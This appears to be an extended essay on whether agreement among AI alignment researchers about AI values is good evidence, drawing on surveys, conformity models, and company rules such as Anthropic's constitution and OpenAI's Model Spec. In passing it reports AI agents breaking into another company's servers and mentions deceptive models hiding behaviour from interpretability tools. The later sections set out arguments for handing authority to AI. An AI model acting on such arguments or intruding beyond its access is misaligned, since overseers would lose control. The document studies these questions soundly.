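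Weatherall and O'Connor built a computer model of scientists in Maitland's position. Ten scientists choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 55%. Each round, each scientist tries their preferred treatment five times, shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. They also gain something for each of these colleagues who makes the same choice and lose something for each who doesn't. The size of this gain or loss is the strength of conformity.

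With no conformity, all ten scientists came to believe in and use the better treatment in 96% of runs. With a conformity strength of 0.1, they all used the better treatment in only 55% of runs, all used the worse one in 44%, and split between the two in 1%. This is a strong pull in this model, because if one more colleague uses the worse treatment than the better one, the pull towards it is four times the better treatment's real advantage.

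With a strength of 1, all ten scientists made the same choice in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In the rest, some of them, like Maitland, made a choice they didn't believe was better. An outsider who saw only their choices would have thought they agreed.

Conformity did more harm when there were more options. With a conformity strength of 0.5, the group settled on the best of three treatments 34% of the time, the best of four 25% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Without conformity, it found the best of five more than 88% of the time. There are many more than five possible descriptions of a good outcome.

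Conformity did less harm when the better treatment had a larger advantage. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this may be why variolation eventually spread among the English nobility, whose own children were in danger from smallpox, while Viennese doctors in the 1840s rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands. If he was right, the doctors were endangering their patients but not themselves. Similarly, a researcher who endorses the wrong target values is unlikely to suffer for it soon, but disagreeing with colleagues can be unpleasant immediately.

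When conformity was strong in the model, two close-knit groups joined by a single link ended up using different treatments in 25% to 50% of runs. So if researchers agree closely within each organisation but organisations disagree with one another, conformity is one likely reason, though organisations may also hire people who already share their view.

Weatherall and O'Connor warn that many of their model's results change with its settings. Their finding that conformity usually makes groups less accurate held for nearly all settings. But nobody has measured how strongly alignment researchers conform, so the model shows what could happen among them, not how often it does.

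### Evidence from the alignment field

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, Berg and colleagues also asked researchers whether they agreed with various statements, and then what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. Comparing the two sets of answers can reveal pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group are wrong about what most other members believe.

The researchers misjudged one another on several questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) within five years, but they thought the community did. They predicted that others would see making AI more capable and making it safe as incompatible goals, but most respondents rejected that idea. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community values high intelligence, and underestimated one another's optimism about progress in alignment. But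 they accurately predicted which research directions others found promising, perhaps because people's choice of projects is easy to see.

Some of these errors may not be real. Respondents guessed the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their guesses with the answers of its own volunteers from LessWrong. If the volunteers were unusual, a correct guess about the community would have counted as a mistake.

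Similar errors about target values could make a divided group look united. Suppose four of the ten researchers doubt that people should stay in charge, but each thinks the other nine are sure of it. All four keep quiet to avoid an argument they expect to lose, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation that they have no doubts. AE Studio did not report this kind of comparison for target values, so its survey can't show whether this happens.

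Companies can also affect which opinions outsiders see. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation, told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's papers and blog posts. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company said it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

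These are anonymous accounts of one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this would be harder now.

This kind of review can make researchers appear to agree even if none of them changes her mind. Suppose staff write ten papers that support their company's published values and ten that criticise them. If reviewers approve nine of the supportive papers and three of the critical ones, 75% of the papers that outsiders see will support those values, although the staff are evenly divided.

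ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

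The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into another company's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

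The public statements don't show which account is right. The effect on other employees depends mainly on which one they believe. Those who believe the company may just take more care with confidential documents, while those who believe the researchers may stop raising objections.

None of this evidence directly measures pressure over target values. AE Studio asked mostly about research and timelines, the former employees described how the company reviews publications, and the dismissals concerned confidential information and outside oversight. A researcher who would hesitate to criticise her employer's safety record might willingly say that its AI systems should give more weight to animals.

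### Reasons not to dismiss the agreement

Deferring to others is often sensible. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss earlier work by Kevin Zollman, who found that conformity can make a group more accurate if its members can share their opinions but not their evidence. If three researchers independently form views that are each right 70% of the time, and then all adopt the majority view, each will be right about 78% of the time.

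The researchers were right to defer, but the reader should give their agreement less weight than three separate opinions. Because the three were bound to end up agreeing, their agreement supports their conclusion by 0.784 / 0.216, or about 3.6 to 1, compared with about 12.7 to 1 if they had agreed without conferring.

A group can also enforce a view that is true. A hospital today might dismiss a surgeon who refused to wash her hands, but that would be no reason to doubt that handwashing prevents infection. Anyone who doubted it could check infection rates instead of relying on surgeons' opinions. The death rate in Semmelweis's clinic was about 10% before he made students wash their hands, and it then fell sharply. Pressure makes agreement less informative but doesn't weaken other evidence. This is less reassuring for target values, because there is much less evidence apart from people's judgements.

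People who seem to be conforming may sincerely hold the view. Weatherall and O'Connor note that Semmelweis's colleagues may have found his theory so implausible that his results didn't convince them, regardless of one another's opinions. Likewise, a researcher who rejects handing power to AI may find the arguments for it weak.

Open dissent is also common in the alignment field. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as calling the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". This research tries to work out how the parts of an AI system produce its behaviour. Hendrycks attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. A group of researchers also publicly warned of groupthink in research on whether AI systems scheme against their users. According to AE Studio's summary of its respondents' comments, which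 it produced with a language model, many described the field as insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers.

This makes it less likely that researchers are afraid to disagree in general. But most of these disputes concern methods and research quality, and people who argue freely about interpretability may still hesitate to say that humanity should give up control. The CaML poll and Wei Dai's posts on metaethics show that some people do disagree openly about values, but neither shows how many others keep quiet.

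### Tests for pressure and copying

A surveyor could test for social pressure by randomly assigning half of 200 researchers to answer under their own names and the other half to answer anonymously. If 90% of the named group and 70% of the anonymous group endorsed the description, about 20% of researchers would probably endorse it in public without believing it.

In a small field, people may not trust a promise of anonymity, since their age, employer and speciality could identify them. The surveyor can protect them better by having each researcher toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. The question could be "Do you doubt that people should stay in charge?" If 65 out of 100 say yes, about 50 of them probably got heads. The other 15 came from the 50 or so who got tails, which suggests that about 30% have doubts. Nobody can tell whether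 any one person's "yes" came from the coin or from real doubt. This method needs a large sample, so it would not work for the ten researchers alone.

Another test is to record opinions before any discussion. Lorenz and colleagues think their results show the value of collecting estimates before people can influence one another. If nine of the ten researchers had written down nearly the same view before they met, copying within the group can't explain their agreement, though shared background still could. If only five had, the other five changed their minds later, and copying could be the reason.

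With more people, an organiser could randomly divide forty researchers into four groups to discuss the question separately. If all four reached the same conclusion even though their early majorities differed, the arguments probably had more influence than the majorities. If each group ended up with whichever view was ahead at the start, its members were probably following one another. In an artificial music market that Lorenz and colleagues mention, almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners could see how often others had downloaded it.

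The reader can also check whether dissent has hurt people's careers. She could list people who publicly rejected a popular target and compare their later jobs, grants and invitations with those of similar colleagues who accepted it. But a short list is hard to interpret. There may be few public dissenters because nearly everyone agrees, or because dissent is so damaging that hardly anyone risks it.

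Tenured professors and retired researchers can reject a company's account of good values without risking a salary, so comparing their answers with those of company employees can help show whether fear of losing a job explains the agreement. Suppose 85% of employees endorse the account, but only 55% of tenured professors who do similar research do. Fear could explain the difference, but companies may also hire people who already agree with them. If 85% of both groups endorse it, fear of losing a job is unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement. The professors might still want their colleagues' approval, so it would help to survey them anonymously as well.

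## Comparing researchers with people and systems outside the field

A tenured professor who studies alignment may not depend on an AI company for a salary, but has probably read much the same papers as the company's employees. People further from the field have not, so if a nurse in Nairobi, a Kant scholar and a campaigner against facial recognition all endorsed the ten researchers' description, shared reading would be unlikely to explain their agreement.

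### What outside agreement rules out

Suppose the reader considers three explanations of the ten endorsements and assumes, for simplicity, that exactly one is true. She then asks a group of outsiders, who also endorse the description. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes her view.

| Explanation of the ten endorsements | Probability before | Chance that the outsiders would endorse | Probability after |
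|---|---|---|---|
| The field's own background | 50% | 0.2 | 20% |
| A wider culture that the outsiders share | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Insight | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |

Insight is now a more likely explanation for the agreement, but so is the wider culture, and the two are still equally probable. Telling them apart would require outsiders from a culture where the description isn't already popular. Even then, human nature could explain the agreement, for example through an evolved preference for one's own kind.

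The reader needs to compare the researchers with people who can judge the question and who lack the particular influence she is worried about. Independence alone is not enough, because someone who answers by tossing a coin is independent of the researchers but gives a worthless answer.

### Philosophers

Moral philosophers have thought about values for longer than most alignment researchers, though their training doesn't protect them from every bias. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions and was completed by 1,785 (23%). The figures below are for respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one view or give another answer.

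| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | An objective list of goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasure or other experiences 13% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 27%, neither 18% |
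| Would you enter the experience machine? | No 77%, yes 13% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties, and consequentialism from results. An objective list contains things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are supposed to be good for people whether or not they want them. The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give someone a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences.

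No moral theory has majority support among philosophers, so a target built on one theory would conflict with what most of them believe. Most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read used preferences as a stand-in for values. The researchers may have chosen preferences only because they could measure them. If they instead believed that satisfying preferences is what makes a life good, their view would differ from that of most philosophers, only 19% of whom favour that theory.

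Philosophers with rival theories do agree about some things, such as refusing the experience machine. Their refusal counts against an AI system that would put everyone in a state of artificial bliss. But philosophers, like everybody else, may also simply be attached to the lives they already have.

The survey gives some support to the part of the description about animals. About 45% of respondents thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, as did 49% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act. About 65% of those asked accepted that some fish are conscious. Someone can eat meat and still think animals' interests deserve some weight, so support for the description's modest wording may be higher than 45%. None of the survey's 100 questions was about whether people should stay in charge of AI.

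Philosophers share a background too. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80% described their approach as analytic, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers from outside six English-speaking countries only if they published in English. They left out questions from non-Western traditions because they found none that suited a multiple-choice format and that enough respondents would know. They decline to present the results as a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

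### Limited agreement across rival theories

People who disagree about moral theory can still agree on a narrower claim. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 authors, many of them philosophers and economists, agreed on such a claim about a famous problem in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

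The philosopher Derek Parfit described the problem in 1984. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each scored at 100, their total well-being is one trillion. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, each scored at 1, their total is two trillion. The second future is therefore better under any theory that ranks futures by total well-being. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and avoiding it became a central aim of research in the field.

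The 29 authors agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that the problem is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true.

They give different arguments for these claims. One is that people can't grasp very large numbers, so their sense of repugnance may mislead them. Another is that we should accept the conclusion because, as proofs show, any theory that avoids it must give up some other attractive principle. A third is that "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context, which would make the Repugnant Conclusion ill-defined. The second and third can't both be right, and Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that some of them reject arguments that others accept.

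They reached the conclusion by different routes, so a mistake in one would not undermine the others. This makes their agreement less fragile than that of ten people who rely on one argument. A shared gut reaction is also a poor explanation for the agreement, since people usually react to the conclusion by rejecting any theory that implies it.

A signed statement still supports only limited conclusions, because it lists the people who agreed but doesn't show how many others would have refused. Some of the signatories also had ties to the alignment field's network. Two worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and one worked at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation. Another was William MacAskill, who later co-wrote Forethought's essay on convergence.

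The ten researchers could copy the format. They might find that they all agree an AI system should never treat animals' suffering as irrelevant, but disagree about how much it matters and why. Readers would learn more from a list of what the researchers don't claim than from another general endorsement.

### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study problems such as biased hiring software and decisions that people cannot appeal. They work on the same technology as alignment researchers, but often with different colleagues. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI ethics is from AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment.

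One study used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and mapped the network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

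The separation is real, but the 83% figure overstates it. About half of the authors in the network had a mixed record, although one mixed paper was enough to count. Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

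If the two fields agreed about target values, this separation would make their agreement more informative, because fewer researchers could have picked up the view from a co-author. But it would not show that the fields had reached the view independently, since people read papers by authors they have never worked with, and everyone in this network publishes at computing conferences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One of them read every paper's title and abstract and recorded the risks it addressed. Papers in both fields addressed systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Other risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered workplace management by algorithm and the collection of data without consent, while safety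 papers covered AI systems that improve themselves or tamper with their own reward signals.

These shared worries are mostly about obstacles, and people with different goals can face the same obstacle. An opaque system is a problem both for someone who fears losing control of it and for someone whose loan application it rejected. They can agree that AI should be transparent without sharing a goal, just as people with very different aims can all value good health. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. An ethics researcher might well respond to the claim that people should stay in charge of their own future by asking which people that includes.

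Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two sets of papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because the language of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. This could mean that the fields' ideas are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may recently have made scientific prose more uniform, which would produce the same result.

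### The public

Most members of the public have read neither field's papers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, so they weren't limited to agreeing on options the company had written. But they were asked about a chatbot, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would want from a system that could shape humanity's future.

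*Collective Constitutional AI* by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), the paper on this exercise, begins with its own claim of a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones who decide how language models behave. All seven authors worked for the two organisations that ran the exercise, so a reader could ask the same questions about this claim as about the ten researchers' description, starting with who agrees.

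OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Others lived in Mexico, Chile, South Africa, Kenya, India, Japan and several European countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

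The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures participants' agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, since they never judged the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Where the document is vague, the model may have matched people's rankings because it had learned what people like. OpenAI also notes that participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A study like this can easily miss the conflicts between values that matter most for the ten researchers' description.

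Everyone in the sample could read English, which limits how well the sample can rule out a shared culture as an explanation. A Kenyan who reads English has access to many of the same books, films and websites as a Californian. Answers from a neighbour who reads only Swahili would test that explanation better.

The follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how a summary can make a group look more united than it is. It published about 15,000 criteria that OpenAI's participants had rated or written for judging replies. Some of these criteria conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context.

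Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria and a short version with up to four highly rated, compatible ones for each request. They say the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Someone who saw only the short version would find no disagreement because the method removed it.

They then tested both versions on new replies, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. The criteria predicted which of two replies an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The combined ranking was easier to predict than individual preferences because averaging had cancelled out many of the differences between people.

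Neither exercise put the same questions to researchers, but Dreksler and colleagues gave one survey to both the 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults chosen to be nationally representative. The table compares the two groups' answers about AI systems that have subjective experience.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that such systems will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
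| Median probability that they will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median confidence needed before giving a system some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems | 46% agree, 25% disagree | 59% agree, 14% disagree |

AI researchers and the public were both divided on whether society should protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If working on AI gave people special insight into this question, the researchers' answers would probably have differed more from the public's. Either the public shares the insight or neither group has much. However, the sample covered AI researchers in general, and alignment researchers may have thought about the question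 more.

The groups differed more about what to do. The public was more supportive of bans, regulation and immediate safeguards than researchers were. It was also more willing to grant these systems rights such as maintenance and access to energy (49%, compared with 35% of researchers).

### AI models as witnesses

Putting the description to nine AI models may produce far fewer than nine independent answers, even if different companies made the models. It would still be convenient, because models have no careers to protect and can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon.

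Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on a task with known answers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar". The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, the nine were worth:

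9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

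Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the effective number, to 1.94.

On the three sets of questions Kohli used, ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models' answers were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. The human figures are rough because Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled totals as if the annotators were interchangeable, and this method can't detect two people who regularly make the same mistakes. Kohli also counted the human majority's answer as correct, so a model's "error" on an ambiguous sentence may only be a minority reading.

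Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

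Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In a panel of better models, each model will be right more often, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by comparing answers. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

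Both studies used tasks with an agreed answer, so they can't show how correlated models' errors about values are. Kohli's panel attempted one task closer to values, choosing the better of two replies to a user. On that task, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

Another reason to discount models' outputs about target values is that developers train models on large amounts of human writing, which can include the moral philosophy and online essays that the ten researchers read. Output that agrees with the description may be repeating those sources, much as the newspapers of 1918 repeated one dispatch.

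AI companies choose which values to train their models to follow. If a company's written principles include keeping people in charge, its model will probably endorse that view, but it would probably have endorsed the opposite if the company had written that instead. The model's agreement is therefore little evidence that the company's values are right.

A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same text and then on opposite principles. If each copy defended the principles it was trained on, their endorsements would be worthless as evidence. If both criticised the same principle, that would be more informative, though their shared training text could still explain the agreement.

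Models can also help by producing objections to the description that none of the ten researchers had considered. The reader can assess these objections on their merits.

### When outsiders disagree

Suppose 90% of alignment researchers endorse the description and only 40% of the public do. The researchers may be biased, they may have thought about the question more, the two groups may have understood the description differently, or all three may be true.

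Bias is more likely when researchers differ from outsiders in a way that serves the researchers' interests. For example, AI researchers were less likely than the public to want a rule against building systems with subjective experience, and such a rule could keep researchers from doing interesting work. Self-interest is a poorer explanation when researchers accept a view that goes against their interests, such as one that limits their own experiments.

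If researchers hold their view because they have reflected more, outsiders should move towards it when they have the same chance to reflect. An organiser could randomly choose half of 400 members of the public to spend a weekend hearing the best arguments on both sides. If 40% of those who stayed at home endorsed the description and 65% of those who attended did, hearing the arguments would account for about half of the 50-point gap between the public and the researchers. The rest could come from bias or from the researchers' years of thought. People who oppose the description would need to help choose the speakers, because otherwise attendees might be swayed by one-sided arguments.

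Reflection can also widen the gap between a group's views and other people's for good reasons. The first Europeans to argue for religious toleration disagreed with most of their neighbours, and a survey would have counted against them.

The simplest possibility to check is that researchers and the public understood the question differently. Dreksler and colleagues gave both groups the same definition of subjective experience, but most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, and most researchers did not. Many members of the public may therefore have understood a rule against building systems with subjective experience as a rule against AI therapists and judges. A survey could test this by describing one system, including what it can do and whether it feels anything, and asking both groups whether a company should build it.

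## Three claims assessed from start to finish

Alignment researchers often seem to agree that the values given to AI should include compassion, that AI systems should accept human oversight for now, and that humanity should keep its options open and reflect before it locks in its values. The reader can apply all the steps to each claim.

The likelihood ratios below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often researchers would endorse a mistaken claim about values, so every range depends on inputs that readers have to judge and could reasonably judge differently. The ranges cover only what the agreement adds, since readers can weigh the arguments for each claim separately. They also leave out the limit set by any doubt about whether the people who agree have access to moral truth.

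### Compassion as one of AI's values

The evidence for agreement on compassion comes from a 2026 poll in which CaML asked whether, insofar as alignment keeps promoting sets of characteristics such as helpful, harmless, honest and corrigible (willing to accept correction), compassion should be one of them. Of those who voted, 89% agreed, the largest majority in any of the 15 polls. The average answer was +2.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The 15 polls drew 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 each.

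Voters could agree with this claim without saying how much compassion should count or what it should take priority over. One person who agreed added "be careful what you wish for", and one who disagreed thought that compassion was poorly defined and could turn out more or less paternalistic. Suppose a man with diabetes asks an AI system to order him a cake. One voter may think a compassionate system would talk him out of it, and another that it would order the cake.

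The question also didn't specify who should receive the compassion. CaML wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, but the poll counted a voter who pictured a chatbot comforting a widow the same as one who pictured caged hens. Voters were split over whether the field neglects non-human suffering, so the 89% may not agree that the compassion should extend to animals.

Even the average is hard to interpret. In the post inviting people to vote, CaML told them to treat their level of agreement as their confidence in the statement. A score of +2.4 would then mean about 74% confidence, but some voters probably used the scale to show how strongly they felt. One commenter did not put much weight on the results because his own answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. Another had changed an answer after learning from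 a comment that CaML meant something else.

The voters were people who came across the poll on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. CaML also advertised it on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some voters may not work on alignment at all. CaML did not put the question to its panel of 14 researchers, and the voters' answers are a poor guide to what the panel would have said. In another of the polls, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was split, with an average of +0.4. The panel might well have liked compassion even more than the voters did, since many of its members work on animal welfare.

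Selection bias is an obvious explanation for the 89%. Effective altruism attracts people who want to relieve suffering, and researchers in AE Studio's survey scored high on compassion. CaML, which exists to promote compassion in AI, wrote the question and describes it as pointing directly at its core mission. People who share that mission were probably more likely to notice the poll and answer it. But CaML also published results that suited it less, including the split over non-human suffering, and called for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field.

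Social pressure may also have played a part. The panel answered privately, whereas the voters used a public forum, and few people like to be seen opposing compassion. Insight is also possible, because people who have spent years thinking about suffering may have found good reasons to want AI systems to care about it.

Agreement from outside the forum would help distinguish between these explanations. Dreksler and colleagues found wide support for protecting animals among AI researchers in general, which makes it less likely that concern for animals is limited to effective altruists. But wanting society to protect animals is different from wanting an AI system to feel or show compassion.

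We can't count OpenAI's endorsement of "care" as further outside support for compassion. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is "care". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An accountant could do all three without feeling compassion for clients. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed that the company had also cut back its passages on kindness and loving humanity, which it treated as style guidance. He thought this was a mistake.

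She can do the calculation for the weakest version of the claim, that an AI system should have some compassion for those its actions affect. Suppose she thinks a typical voter would agree with probability 0.9 if this were correct, and between 0.6 and 0.9 if it were not. If the second probability is also 0.9, the poll doesn't change her odds that the claim is correct. If it is 0.6, each endorsement multiplies those odds by 1.5 and each refusal divides them by 4, so with 89% in favour the average voter multiplies them by about 1.23. If the correlation between voters' errors is between 0.3 and 0.6, about a hundred voters count as between 1.7 and 3.3 independent people. Across the range from 0.6 to 0.9, the whole poll therefore multiplies her odds by between 1 and 2.

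A reader who started at 50% would end up somewhere between 50% and 67%. Many readers would start at 90% or more for a claim this modest, and the poll could raise a reader at 90% to 95% at most. Only the 89% is measured, so the reader has to judge how likely the forum's users would be to favour compassion if they were wrong, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The poll question didn't cover CaML's own aim, compassion for all sentient beings, so the ratio for that aim is close to 1.

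### Human oversight for now

There is no polling to support the claim that AI should accept human oversight for now. The most visible evidence is that two rival companies have written this requirement into the rules for their models.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. When aims conflict, the company wants Claude generally to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says it wants this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

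OpenAI's revised Model Spec addresses similar topics. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't give an answer, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz welcomed a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models should also make their actions easy to follow and report any sign that something has gone wrong with their values or with the oversight itself. OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

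Mowshowitz describes OpenAI as guiding its models mainly with principles and rules of action, and Anthropic as putting more emphasis on character and virtue. If people who disagree about how to guide an AI system still want it to accept correction, that agreement is less likely to come from a quirk of either approach.

Anthropic and OpenAI also give different reasons for their positions, which affects how long the agreement would last. If a model disagreed with its operators a thousand times and was right every time, Anthropic's worry about flawed values would carry less weight. OpenAI's concern for human agency would be just as strong, because the model would still be making people's choices for them, even if it chose well.

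### Whether company rules show researchers' beliefs

A company can have reasons for a rule that are unrelated to whether the rule is morally right. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. Customers don't want to pay for a model that refuses correction, and such a model would alarm regulators. So both companies would probably have adopted some rule of this kind even if the best moral argument were against it.

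OpenAI also gives a reason of principle. *Our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would have to settle moral questions on a very large scale. It accepts that some people may disagree with the result in a particular case. A researcher at OpenAI could be one of them. She might think that a model should sometimes disobey, but still accept the rule herself because she doesn't trust any company to choose the exceptions.

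Similarly, an employee's opinion may not be the company's. OpenAI published an essay by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees.

The two sets of rules are also not independent. Several of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI, and both companies hire from the same small field. The rules are good evidence of what the companies want from their models this year, but weak evidence of what their several thousand employees believe, and even weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

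### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A public argument in November 2026 showed how much disagreement the words "for now" can cover. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and didn't say how many employees held the view.

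Supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars. They think people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, if AI systems become clearly better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to give them control could look irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, including one that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

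Executives at rival companies objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

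Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

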